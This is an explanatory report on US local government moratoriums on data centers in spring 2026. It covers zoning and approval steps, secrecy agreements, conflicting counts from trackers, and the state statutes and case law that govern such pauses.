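# Local moratoriums on data centers in the United States, April 2026

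## What is a data center moratorium?

On April 21, 2026, the Board of Commissioners of Orange County, North Carolina, voted 6–0 to stop approving large data centers for one year. In the county's release, *Orange County Board of Commissioners Approves One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the chair, Jean Hamilton, said the county needed the time to study how these facilities would affect its natural resources and infrastructure.

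A moratorium, or pause, is a period when a government temporarily stops accepting or approving one type of development while it studies the effects and writes rules. In April 2026, counties and cities in many parts of the United States, as well as a water utility, adopted or debated pauses on data centers. Most acted after residents objected to the very large facilities that technology companies want to build for artificial intelligence (AI).

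### Data centers, old and new

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. For example, when someone plays a YouTube video, a server in a data center retrieves the file and sends it (City of Charlotte, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Some companies run data centers for their own use. Others rent space in a building that another firm operates, or pay for cloud services.

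Industry analysts call the biggest data centers hyperscale. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) defines a hyperscale data center as one with at least 5,000 servers, at least 10,000 square feet of floor space and an electrical rating above 100 megawatts (MW). The power rating matters most, because many supermarkets have more than 10,000 square feet of floor space.

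AI campuses also differ from older server buildings in their power use. Ordinary computing runs on central processors, which in early 2025 drew 150 to 350 watts each. AI training uses large numbers of graphics processors at once, each rated at up to 700 watts and running close to that limit for long periods. All of this power turns to heat, and cooling takes about 40 percent of a data center's electricity, compared with roughly half for the computing equipment itself, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026).

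Older hyperscale data centers typically connected to the grid at 20 to 50 MW, Nichols (2025) reports in *The Physical Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for city and county planners. Developers now ask utilities for 300 to 1,000 MW for a single campus, which may hold several server buildings and its own substations. The average has grown less, from 25 MW in 2020 to nearly 80 MW for data centers entering service in 2025, according to federal figures that the University of Florida cites.

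A hundred megawatts is enough for about 80,000 American homes. The Congressional Research Service gets that figure by taking the 876,000 megawatt-hours that 100 MW supplies when running every hour of the year and dividing by the 10,566 kilowatt-hours an average household uses a year. The same power covers fewer homes in hot weather, when each home draws more. Michigan Public, in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), equates 300 MW with roughly 200,000 homes on a summer day, or about 67,000 per hundred megawatts. On the year-round measure, a 1,000 MW campus uses as much electricity as about 800,000 homes, more than all but the largest American counties have.

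### From land purchase to building permit

Procedures differ from place to place, but a large project usually needs most of the following decisions, in roughly this order.

| Step | What it settles | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Who controls the site, often on condition that the project goes ahead | Landowner and developer |
| Zoning category | Which land use in the local code a data center counts as | Planning or zoning staff |
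| Rezoning, if needed | Whether the site may change from, say, farmland to industry | Elected council or county board, after a planning commission review and a public hearing |
| Special use permit, if needed | Whether this project suits this site, and on what conditions | Planning commission, zoning board or elected board, depending on the place |
| Site plan | Layout, drainage, noise control, landscaping | Planning board or staff |
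| Utility agreements | How much power and water the site gets, and on what terms | The utilities, whose rates state or local regulators approve |
| Building permit | Whether the construction drawings meet the building code | Building department staff |

The approval process can take years. Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart for Maryland, allows 12 to 24 months for rezoning, 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan, 6 to 9 for the site plan, another 6 to 9 for engineering plans, and then a few months for grading and building permits. Done one after another, these stages take 39 to 65 months. A developer who finds land already zoned for data centers saves the year or two that rezoning takes.

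The early steps often happen out of public view. In March 2025, three men offered Timothy Grosser, a doctor in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for a 250-acre farm. They would not name the company behind the offer and wanted him to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to discuss the project. Grosser refused, but 18 of the 20 residents who received offers signed contracts to sell if the project proceeds (Kainz, 2025, *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*).

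Public officials also sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). The sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found them in at least 25 of 31 data center projects they surveyed in Virginia. Companies say they need secrecy to keep their plans from competitors. Wes Cummins, who heads the developer Applied Digital, also told NPR that an unannounced campus is inside information for a publicly traded company, and that an NDA keeps local officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. Some projects go ahead without NDAs. Officials in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, signed none for a $10 billion data center and posted the contracts, land appraisals, and water and power agreements on the parish website.

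Wisconsin Watch reported how a data center project in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000, advanced before it was announced. The city's development corporation signed an NDA in December 2023 with an unknown company called Balloonist LLC. In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with a second unknown company, Degas LLC, and in November it created a special tax district to help pay for the project. The agendas and minutes for those two meetings didn't mention a data center. The development corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after the NDA, and Meta confirmed at the end of that year that the project was its own.

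How much say residents get after a data center is announced depends largely on the zoning. Where the code allows data centers by right, staff must approve any plan that meets the written standards, without a hearing. Where the code requires a special use permit (called a conditional use permit in many places), the board reviews each project individually, usually with a public hearing, and can attach conditions or refuse. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Data center development* (2026), tells developers to expect rezoning or a special permit for large campuses. Nichols, who examines the codes from a planner's perspective, finds that many AI facilities still qualify by right.

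Data centers get their electricity through a separate process. Most buy it from the local utility, which studies whether its lines and power plants can carry the load and then negotiates a contract. Some developers build their own power plants instead. Where state agencies decide where transmission lines and power plants go, a county board may vote on the server buildings but not on the lines and plants that supply them.

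### Why older zoning codes have no category for them

Zoning codes divide land into residential, commercial and industrial uses, and many do not mention data centers. Planning staff then classify a data center under the closest listed use, usually warehouse or light industry. St. Charles, Missouri, classified data centers as warehouses until 2025, as the council acknowledged in the papers for its *Special Session of the City Council* (2025).

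A data center looks like other industrial buildings from the road, but it runs all night and has few trucks or workers. Gordon (2026) argues in *Data centers are here, and more are coming* that industrial zoning rules were written for daytime shifts, truck traffic and large workforces. According to *Moratorium Nation*, a legal survey of pauses on data centers and energy projects (Bommarito, 2026), a hyperscale building can use up to 50 times as much power per square foot as a typical commercial building and may employ only 50 to 150 people once open.

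If a zoning code classifies data centers as warehouses and allows warehouses by right, a developer can build a 100 MW campus without a public hearing. In April 2024, two months after Menomonie, Wisconsin, signed an NDA with Balloonist LLC, its city council defined "warehousing" to include data centers. Residents learned of a $1.6 billion proposal in July 2025, and the mayor put it on hold that September. In January 2026, the council reversed that change and adopted separate rules for data centers. About 40 percent of the pause ordinances that Bommarito analyzed cite a gap in existing rules as a reason for the pause.

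### What counts as a moratorium

Under Bommarito's definition, a moratorium is temporary, is part of an active planning process, and addresses problems the government has identified. Orange County's pause meets all three conditions. It lasts a year, the commissioners told staff to draft new rules for large data centers, and staff had already presented concerns about electricity demand, water, neighboring land uses and utility costs.

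Unlike a moratorium, a ban is a permanent change to the law. Groton, Connecticut, first paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for one year and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for campaigners. At one meeting on May 5, 2026, the commissioners of Bulloch County, Georgia, extended their pause to the end of the year and then, in a separate 5–0 vote, began amending the zoning code to prohibit data centers, as the Statesboro Herald reported in *Commissioners extend both moratoriums, step toward outright ban on data centers* (2026).

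An administrative delay, in which staff leave applications unprocessed, can have the same effect as a moratorium while it lasts. It is harder to defend in court because no elected body has voted for it or set an end date. A permanent zoning change lets applications keep moving, but under new rules. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, concluded that state law did not let it adopt a moratorium. It ended by-right approval instead, so each new project needs a special exception.

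News reports use these terms loosely, and "one-year ban" nearly always means a moratorium. Not all moratoriums have all three elements. Only 64 percent of the ordinances in Bommarito's analysis explicitly state that the government intends to study the issue, and several have no fixed end date. Governments also extend some moratoriums. Charlotte's council, for example, adopted a 150-day pause in June 2026 and in October extended it to as late as October 2027. The three elements are therefore more useful for testing whether a moratorium is sound than for describing every measure called a moratorium.

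The wording of a moratorium determines what it stops. The St. Charles council barred staff from accepting or processing applications for building permits, site plans, variances, floodplain permits, conditional uses, grading or occupancy for new or expanded data centers. Charlotte's moratorium allows existing data centers to keep running and builders to finish projects that were already approved. A moratorium can also end early, as in the city of Mason, Michigan, which lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks, once it had adopted a new zoning district for data centers.

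### The pauses before April 2026

Residents who asked for pauses complained mainly about rising electricity bills, heavy water use, constant noise, exhaust from backup generators, lost farmland and property value, large tax breaks that brought few permanent jobs, and deals that officials had negotiated in secret.

Peculiar, Missouri, adopted a 100-day moratorium on data centers as early as August 2024, according to *Missouri Moratoria*, a page of Bommarito's online inventory. Marshall County, Indiana, adopted a two-year moratorium in February 2025 that also covered solar farms, battery storage and carbon capture.

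Counties in Georgia came next. Douglas County paused data centers for 90 days in March 2025. Coweta County paused them for 180 days after a developer proposed a campus of about 830 acres, reported to cost $17 billion. In July, DeKalb County adopted a 100-day pause in response to plans for a 95-acre campus in Ellenwood, and its commissioners have extended it more than once. Troup County adopted a 90-day pause after a proposal for a campus that would draw nearly 600 MW.

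St. Charles drew national attention that August. A developer using the name Spark Innovations LLC had applied to build on 440 acres in a project called Cumulus, and an NDA barred the mayor, Dan Borgmeyer, from telling residents which larger company was behind it. Residents objected to the secrecy and feared that their water would be contaminated. The developer withdrew its zoning application (KCUR, 2025), but the council still met in special session on August 22 and passed a one-year moratorium, which all ten members had sponsored. Kainz describes St. Charles as the first American city to stop data center construction for a year; Peculiar's earlier pause was much shorter. According to St. Louis Magazine's *St. Louis aldermen will consider data center moratorium*, the planning chief of nearby St. Louis soon suggested that the city either copy the measure or write interim zoning rules.

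In September, Prince George's County, Maryland, adopted a six-month pause, and Jerome Township, Ohio, adopted a nine-month pause. Michigan townships began adopting moratoriums in November, starting with Pittsfield and Howell. A developer had planned a $1 billion, Meta-backed campus on more than 1,000 acres in Howell Township. The township board adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer later withdrew the rezoning request. By December, developers were considering at least 16 sites in ten counties of Michigan's Lower Peninsula, and Springfield Township, Grand Blanc Township and the city of Saginaw were among the next to adopt moratoriums.

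Fulton County, Indiana, adopted a one-year moratorium in the first week of March 2026. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, voted one down after a state senator wrote that the county had no authority to adopt it and threatened legal action, as States Newsroom reported in *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026).

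## How many places paused data centers in spring 2026?

Between 21 and 32 local governments and agencies adopted a pause on data centers in April 2026, judging by Bommarito's inventory, the most detailed public list. The real number is probably higher, since Bommarito relied mostly on records published online and small townships may keep theirs on paper. At the end of April, Bommarito's website showed 148 local pauses in force across the country, most of them covering data centers.

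### The April decisions

The inventory dates 46 measures to April. Two concern only cryptocurrency mining, and one, in Everett, Massachusetts, is a proposed restriction rather than a moratorium. The table lists the other 43. Of these, 21 passed, 11 were only proposals or requests, and the status of 11 is unclear.

Some cases are unclear because the inventory's status labels contain errors. Orange County's pause is labeled "pending", although the commissioners adopted it on April 21. Detroit's is labeled "active", although it is described as a request on the same line. In the table, "passed" means that Bommarito lists the measure as active or extended and doesn't describe it as a proposal, or that another source confirms the vote. Stateline's *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* confirms the votes in Oklahoma City and in Morgan County, Illinois. "Unclear"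 means that the inventory labels the measure "pending" and gives no further detail. Bommarito gives the month of each measure but not the day.

| Place (all April 2026) | Body | Length | Outcome that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakley, California | City council | 45 days, since extended | Passed |
| Decatur County, Georgia | County board | No end date | Passed |
| Morgan County, Illinois | County board | 6 months | Passed |
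| DeKalb County, Indiana | County board | 6 months | Passed |
| Riley County, Kansas | County board | Not recorded | Passed |
| Dundee Township, Michigan | Township board | Not recorded | Passed |
| Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, Michigan | Tribal government | No end date | Passed |
| Sylvan Township, Michigan | Township board | 6 months | Passed |
| Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, Michigan | Water utility | 12 months | Passed |
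| Orange County, North Carolina | County board | 1 year | Passed (April 21) |
| Avon, Ohio | City council | 6 months | Passed |
| Canton Township, Ohio | Township board | 12 months | Passed |
| Findlay, Ohio | City council | 12 months | Passed |
| Kent, Ohio | City council | 1 year | Passed |
| Massillon, Ohio | City council | 180 days | Passed |
| Providence Township, Ohio | Township board | 12 months | Passed |
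| Ravenna, Ohio | City council | 12 months | Passed |
| Shawnee Township, Ohio | Township board | 18 months | Passed |
| Tiffin, Ohio | City council | 12 months | Passed |
| Oklahoma City, Oklahoma | City council | To the end of 2026 | Passed |
| Pawhuska, Oklahoma | City council | To December 2026 | Passed |
| Champaign County, Illinois | County board | 12 months | Unclear |
| Bangor, Maine | City council | 180 days | Unclear |
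| Saugatuck Township, Michigan | Township board | Not recorded | Unclear |
| Carver, Minnesota | City council | 1 year | Unclear |
| Apex, North Carolina | Town board | 12 months | Unclear |
| Clyde, North Carolina | Town board | 12 months | Unclear |
| Rowan County, North Carolina | County board | 1 year | Unclear |
| Swain County, North Carolina | County board | 12 months | Unclear |
| Wendell, North Carolina | Town board | To late 2026 | Unclear |
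| Tallmadge, Ohio | City council | 6 months | Unclear |
| Manitowoc County, Wisconsin | County board | 18 months | Unclear |
| Denver, Colorado | City council | Not recorded | Weighed |
| Detroit, Michigan | City council | 2 years | Weighed |
| Lowell Township, Michigan | Township board | Not recorded | Weighed |
| Minneapolis, Minnesota | City council | Not recorded | Weighed |
| Jackson County, Missouri | County board | Not recorded | Weighed |
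| Otoe County, Nebraska | County board | Not recorded | Weighed |
| Lewiston, New York | Town board | Not recorded | Weighed |
| Lysander, New York | Town board | Not recorded | Weighed |
| Watauga County, North Carolina | County board | Not recorded | Weighed |
| Cleveland, Ohio | City council | Not recorded | Weighed |
| Seattle, Washington | City council | Not recorded | Weighed |

Ohio, Michigan and North Carolina account for 25 of the 43 places. Most of the 43 are small. Of the six big cities on the list, only Oklahoma City passed a pause in April, and Denver's council passed one in May.

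### What the figure of 222 includes

Bommarito's working paper of April 30, 2026 gives a total of 222 moratoriums in 30 states. The abstract says that 222 communities "have enacted" them, but the body describes 222 measures "enacted or proposed" in a little over 180 local jurisdictions. Two of the 222 entries are catch-alls, one for other reported moratoriums in Michigan and one for proposed or rejected ones in Maryland.

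About 207 of the measures mention data centers, and some of those also cover other kinds of projects. The rest of the measures cover only other kinds of projects. Roughly 40 measures apply to cryptocurrency mining, 16 to battery storage, 8 to solar farms and 3 to wind farms.

The website lists 148 of the same 222 measures as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as replaced, rescinded, or expired, but the paper's table labels more than 60 as pending. If the website is right, governments had already adopted many of those, probably including most of the 11 unclear ones from April.

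The paper dates 59 measures to 2025 and another 130 to the first four months of 2026. Its table lists 128 for those four months: 22 in January, 30 each in February and March, and 46 in April. The other two are proposals in the Massachusetts towns of Gill and Heath, which the table dates to May and marks as not enacted.

Bommarito reports using AI tools for both the research and the drafting. AI agents collected most of the roughly 4,400 documents, and a language model sorted them and extracted the terms of each measure. Bommarito then reviewed the extracted records by hand, but didn't test whether a second reader would code them the same way. Twelve entries rely only on news reports, and seven lines in the published table still contain a "VERIFY" note. Bommarito considers the names of places and states nearly always correct, and finer details more likely to be wrong. The inventory is therefore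 a better guide to where governments took up moratoriums than to how many were in force on a given day.

### Why the counts disagree

Other organizations published very different totals in 2026. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports on a tracker from the National League of Cities, which represents municipal governments. The technology hedge fund Interconnected Capital describes its own tracker, compiled mainly from local news and updated every two weeks, in *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag* (2026). *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) presents figures from GatherGov, which sells monitoring of local government meetings to developers and investors.

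News organizations published several more counts. S&P Global cited a report by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. Chang (2026) gave a total going back to 2023 in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) comes from the Scripps broadcasting group. Tom's Hardware reported a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

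| Count | Date in 2026 | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April 29 | 222 | Measures passed or proposed, including ended ones and some on other infrastructure |
| Interconnected Capital | After April | 50 | Pauses in force |
| DigiTimes, by Chang | June 30 | More than 300 | Temporary and permanent bans since 2023 |
| Bipartisan Policy Center, via S&P Global | July 29 | 54 | Local moratoriums |
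| National League of Cities, via Route Fifty | August | 76 | Local governments that at least attempted a pause or ban |
| GatherGov, by Adhikari | September 10 | 632 | Jurisdictions that took a formal step in 2026, including ordering a study |
| ABC 10 News San Diego | October 7 | Nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties that passed a pause or ban |
| SemiAnalysis, via Tom's Hardware | Mid-October | More than 300 | Local construction moratoriums |

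The largest total, the 632 jurisdictions that "Hit Pause" in GatherGov's headline, is so high mainly because it includes places that haven't paused anything. Only 270 of them had adopted a moratorium, and 25 had extended one. Another 120 had introduced an ordinance, and 232 had told staff or lawyers to study the idea. These groups add up to 647, so some jurisdictions probably appear in more than one. GatherGov used a language model to sort the meeting records, and it has a commercial interest in a large number because its customers pay for early warning of moratoriums. Its 295 adopted or extended pauses are the figure to compare with other counts.

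By the end of April, Interconnected Capital's tracker listed 69 jurisdictions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US*, 50 of these had an active pause and four had a permanent ban, while others were only considering a measure or had let one expire. The article's headline nevertheless described all 69 as blocking new construction, and Deseret News (2026) described them all as having active moratoriums.

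The smallest totals are low because the compilers missed many places. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments nationwide that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban. A tracker at Georgia Tech's Energy Policy and Innovation Center listed almost 40 that had approved one in Georgia alone. If both counts were complete, Georgia would have about half of the national total, and no other count suggests that. Route Fifty says the League's list is far from exhaustive.

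Counts also differ in whether they include pauses that have ended. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* points out that many governments rescind a moratorium or let it lapse once they have permanent rules. The number of pauses in force can therefore fall even while new places adopt them, which can't happen with a count of every pause ever adopted.

DeKalb County, Georgia, could count once, several times or not at all. Its commissioners have repeatedly extended their 100-day pause of 2025, most recently to March 2027. Bommarito combines extensions with the original measure, so DeKalb has one entry. Someone counting each vote separately would count DeKalb several times. But Bommarito labels the entry "replaced", so someone using the labels to count only active pauses would leave DeKalb out, even though its pause is still in effect. Bommarito also doesn't apply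 the rule on extensions evenly, since Oliver County, North Dakota, has three entries, one for each phase of its moratorium.

### Where the pauses are

In Bommarito's inventory, Ohio has 35 measures, Michigan 34, Georgia 24 and North Carolina 19. Iowa follows with 12, then Indiana and Washington with 11 each. Thirteen states account for more than four-fifths of the total. Bommarito finds that the location of the clusters depends more on large proposed projects than on state politics.

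State totals don't show how much land the pauses cover. Fifteen of Ohio's 35 entries are townships, while 18 of Georgia's 24 are counties, which are usually much larger. Older disputes also raise some totals. Most of Washington's entries date from 2018 and concern cryptocurrency mining. Five of North Carolina's also concern cryptocurrency mining, and most of those date from 2023.

The geographic pattern changed over the summer. By September, Georgia led GatherGov's count with 45 jurisdictions in a formal process, followed by North Carolina with 39, Florida with 37, Wisconsin with 36 and New Jersey with 33. Bommarito's April inventory had no entries for Florida or New Jersey and only two for Wisconsin. GatherGov's figures exaggerate the change because they include studies and proposals, but that can't fully explain a jump from no entries to more than 30. Ohio may be missing from GatherGov's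 top five because many of its pauses are in townships, while the company says it follows cities and counties.

Local governments in California acted later. Bommarito counted four there in April. In *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, Ortiz (2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans passed or proposed in the state between June and late October. Nationally, Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

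### Was April the peak?

The number of active moratoriums rose in April and kept rising into the summer. Interconnected Capital's tracker is the best evidence of this trend because its method stays roughly the same over time. It listed 37 active moratoriums at the end of March and 50 after April. The Miami Herald reported more than 60 in early June. Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* reported that by the summer the tracker listed 127 active restrictions, up from 116 two weeks earlier. That two-week increase of 11 was close to the increase of 13 in all of April.

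Bommarito counts 46 measures in April, up from 30 the month before, but much of the increase consists of proposals that were still open when data collection stopped. Without the proposals and the two cryptocurrency entries, April has 32 measures, close to the totals for February and March.

More places acted in May. Stateline reported six-month pauses in Bloomington and Normal, Illinois, and in Camden County, Georgia, and a three-year pause in Huron County, Michigan. Cheyenne, Wyoming, decided against one after a long public hearing. GatherGov found that mentions of data center moratoriums in local meetings passed 100 a month in early 2026 and 800 a month by summer, and were still rising in August. Mentions are a weaker measure than votes, because one contested proposal can come up at many meetings. But votes continued too. Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*, recorded eight new moratoriums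 in one week of September.

Scripps reported on October 7 that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a pause or a ban. Later that month, SemiAnalysis put the number of moratoriums at more than 300. The Scripps figure includes permanent bans, but those are still too rare to account for the whole difference. Probably between 300 and 500 local governments had acted by October, several times the number that Interconnected Capital counted with pauses in force in April. Governments were also keeping existing pauses in place. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 on November 9 to extend its moratorium to June 30, 2027.

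## What gives a local government the power to pause, and where does it end?

In the United States, the power to regulate land belongs to the states, and a county or city can pause data centers only if its state has delegated enough of that power to it. A pause can fail because the local government lacked the authority, skipped a required step, or overrode rights that a developer already held.

### From the state to the county board

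A local government's authority to pause development comes from the state's police power, which is its general power to make laws that protect public health, safety and welfare. The US Constitution leaves this power with the states. Each state passes part of it to local governments through an enabling statute, which sets out who may regulate land and by what procedure. Most of these statutes descend from a model that a federal committee published in the 1920s under Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce. The last step is the local ordinance. Bommarito warns that a moratorium is void if any of these three is missing, however good the reasons for it.

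The Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926 in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*. Under *Euclid*, judges let an elected body's zoning decision stand if reasonable people could disagree about it, without deciding whether it is wise. So a developer will rarely win by arguing that a moratorium is irrational, because a council can point to the power demand, water use and noise of data centers. Those who sued in 2026 relied mainly on other arguments.

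State courts differ in how they treat powers that state law doesn't mention. Under Dillon's Rule, which the Iowa judge John Forrest Dillon set out in 1868, a local government has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grants necessarily imply, and those essential to its purposes. Courts resolve any reasonable doubt against the local government. Under home rule, a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it.

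About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, and many combine it with home rule. Ohio's constitution gives home rule to cities but not to counties or townships, so the one-year pause in the city of Kent has a stronger legal basis than the 18-month pause in Shawnee Township. However, no Ohio appeals court has directly ruled on a moratorium by either a city or a township. A state can also take back power from local governments, as West Virginia did in 2025 for data centers it certifies.

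### States with a moratorium statute

At least 13 states have statutes that authorize local moratoriums and regulate them in some detail, and Bommarito counts at least 18 when he includes briefer provisions. In these states, a court mostly asks whether the local government followed the statute.

North Carolina's statute, G.S. 160D-107, requires every moratorium ordinance to contain four statements:

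- what problem makes the moratorium necessary, which alternatives the government considered, and why they weren't adequate;
- which approvals the moratorium suspends, and how that will help with the problem;
- when the moratorium ends, and why that length is reasonable;
- what the government will do in the meantime.

The statute sets no maximum length. A moratorium of 60 days or less needs a hearing with seven days' published notice, and a longer one needs the same notice and hearing as a zoning change. The government can extend a moratorium only after taking all reasonable and feasible steps to solve the problem that led to it. Projects with building permits, accepted applications for special use permits or vested development plans are exempt, and anyone the moratorium harms can ask a court for expedited review.

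California's statute allows a much shorter initial pause of 45 days, through an urgency ordinance that needs a four-fifths vote of the city council or county board. Extensions can bring the total to two years, and the government must publish a written progress report ten days before the ordinance expires. The government must also find a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. In a 2019 case about charter schools, a state appeals court held that inquiries and meetings with city staff before anyone has applied are not such a threat.

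Imperial County, California, is defending its moratorium against this kind of challenge. The developer of what would be the state's largest data center argues that residents' opposition can't by itself count as a current and immediate threat. At a hearing on July 28, 2026, the court pressed the county to identify the irreparable harm behind its moratorium, according to WilmerHale.

In Washington, a moratorium can last up to six months, or up to a year if the council has a work plan for related studies. The council may adopt the moratorium first and hold a hearing within 60 days. It can renew the moratorium for six months at a time. Each renewal requires a new hearing and new findings, but the statute sets no limit on the total length.

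Other states' statutes vary in length and in what they require.

| State | Length | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 12 months | Only while the planning commission is finishing a comprehensive plan |
| Maine | 180 days, renewable | Only to prevent a shortage of public facilities or to fix inadequate rules |
| Minnesota | 12 months, extendable to about 30 | The city must have a comprehensive plan or be preparing one |
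| New Hampshire | 1 year | Unusual circumstances that affect the town's ability to provide services |
| Vermont | 2 years, renewable | The town can still approve individual projects after a hearing |
| Wisconsin | 12 months, plus one extension of 6 | County boards can't use the statute |

Several of the April 2026 measures match the initial term in their state's statute: 45 days in Oakley, California; 180 days in Bangor, Maine; and one year in Carver, Minnesota. The 18-month measure in Manitowoc County, Wisconsin, needs another source of authority because the state's statute covers cities but not counties. Madison adopted a one-year moratorium under that statute in January 2026.

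### Georgia and Michigan

Most states have no detailed moratorium statute. Local governments there rely on their general zoning powers, and courts decide case by case whether a pause is reasonable. Judges consider whether the pause has a legitimate purpose, whether its length and scope suit the problem, and whether the government is really working on new rules.

Georgia's courts have been fairly permissive toward moratoriums. In *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems* (2001), the state's Supreme Court held that a temporary moratorium isn't final legislative action, so a government doesn't have to adopt it by ordinance. But a moratorium can't override vested rights, and a developer who applied for a permit before the vote may already have them.

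Michigan's law is less certain. Bommarito writes in one passage that townships get their authority from the state zoning act's section on interim zoning ordinances, and in another that no Michigan statute expressly authorizes moratoriums. Court decisions don't settle the matter. In 1977 the state's Court of Appeals accepted a township's brief moratorium on sewer connections, and a 1983 decision said only that moratoriums may be permissible in some circumstances. No Michigan appeals court has upheld a moratorium longer than six months. Sylvan Township's six-month pause of April 2026 is within what the courts have accepted, but the two-year pause that Detroit considered would exceed it. Michigan State University Extension advises local governments never to adopt a moratorium without a lawyer experienced in land use.

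### States that don't allow moratoriums

Virginia's Supreme Court rejected local moratoriums in 1975, in *Board of Supervisors v. Horne*. Fairfax County had stopped accepting site plans and subdivision plats, the maps that divide land into lots. The court found that the state's zoning statutes gave the county no express or implied power to do this. Two years later it struck down an interim ordinance in Greene County that had put the whole county in a single zoning district. Because of these decisions, Loudoun County ended by-right approval of data centers instead of pausing them.

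Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reached the same result in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), holding that the state's planning code doesn't let a municipality halt development while it revises its zoning. A township can still deny a permit when roads, water or sewers are inadequate, but it has to do so project by project.

New Jersey bans moratoriums by statute, with two narrow exceptions. The first allows a pause of up to six months if a qualified health professional certifies in writing that there is a clear and imminent danger to health. The second covers ordinances that control the timing of growth. The ban doesn't affect the New Jersey places in GatherGov's count that only ordered a study or wrote permanent rules, but a simple one-year pause in the state would be easy to challenge.

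### When a pause becomes a taking

A government with clear authority to impose a moratorium may still owe landowners money. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation, and courts apply this to regulations that go too far, even if the owner keeps the land. In *First English* (1987), the Supreme Court held that when a regulation amounts to a taking, the government must pay for the time the regulation was in force, even if it is later repealed. The Court didn't decide when a moratorium counts as a taking.

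There were two possible tests. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that permanently removes all economic use of land is automatically a taking. For most other regulations, courts use the three factors from *Penn Central* (1978):

1. how much the regulation costs the owner;
2. how far it interferes with expectations on which the owner based an investment;
3. what kind of government action it is, for instance a general rule or one aimed at a particular owner.

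The Court chose between these tests in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). A regional agency had stopped development around Lake Tahoe for about 32 months while it wrote a land use plan, and owners argued that their land had no economic use during that time. The Court ruled against them 6–3, holding that a judge must consider the property over its whole life, including the years after the moratorium ends. Temporary moratoriums therefore fall under the *Penn Central* factors, under which owners rarely win.

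In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Supreme Court decided only that a 32-month moratorium isn't automatically a taking, so a pause of that length could still be one. The Court set no maximum length, but it suggested that moratoriums of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", and it gave weight to the agency's diligence and good faith.

A hypothetical case shows how the factors work. A county pauses all large data centers for one year, exempts applications already filed, and hires a consultant to draft new rules. A developer has bought land there for $20 million but hasn't applied for anything. If the land will be worth the same after the pause and the developer's cost of capital is 8 percent a year, the delay costs it about $1.5 million, or 7 percent of the land's value. That is a small loss by the standards of takings law. The developer's expectations are also fairly weak because it had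 no application or permit to rely on. Since the pause is a general rule with a planning purpose, the county would very likely win.

Suppose the county approves one company's campus, and a second company then applies to build a similar one nearby. Residents object, and the commissioners pause data centers for a year on the second company's land only, without ordering a study. The delay costs about as much as before, so the first factor hardly changes. But the second company had filed an application and paid for engineering under the existing rules, and the county has singled it out. The company could also sue under the Equal Protection Clause. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an owner can sue as a "class of one" if a government intentionally treats it differently from similar owners without a rational basis. The company might still lose on the takings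 claim because its loss is small, but the county would have trouble explaining why it treated the two projects differently.

Vested rights are often more useful to a developer than a takings claim, because a developer who proves them can build. They protect a project from rules adopted after it reaches a certain stage, which depends on state law. In some states a filed application is enough, while others require a permit or substantial spending in reliance on one.

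### Faults that can undo a pause

Bommarito finds that procedural mistakes are the most common reason courts strike down moratoriums. One common mistake is adopting a moratorium by resolution or motion when, as in many states, only an ordinance can suspend a zoning ordinance. In 1993, a South Carolina appeals court threw out the city of Gaffney's moratorium on building permits because the council had adopted it by motion.

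A related mistake is to call a measure a public safety ordinance to act faster. If it actually regulates land use, a court may hold that the government should have followed the zoning procedure, with a planning commission review, published notice and a public hearing. Most states require 10 to 30 days' notice in a newspaper, and a court can invalidate a moratorium for faulty notice even years later.

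Courts also consider a government's written findings and its conduct during the pause. Findings copied from another county's ordinance are weak evidence of a local problem. In *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a moratorium is valid only if the government adopts it in good faith, limits its length, and proceeds promptly with the study. A pause with no end date, like the one Decatur County, Georgia, adopted in April 2026, is especially vulnerable to legal challenge. So is a pause that a government keeps extending, like the one in DeKalb County, Georgia, which now totals about 20 months.

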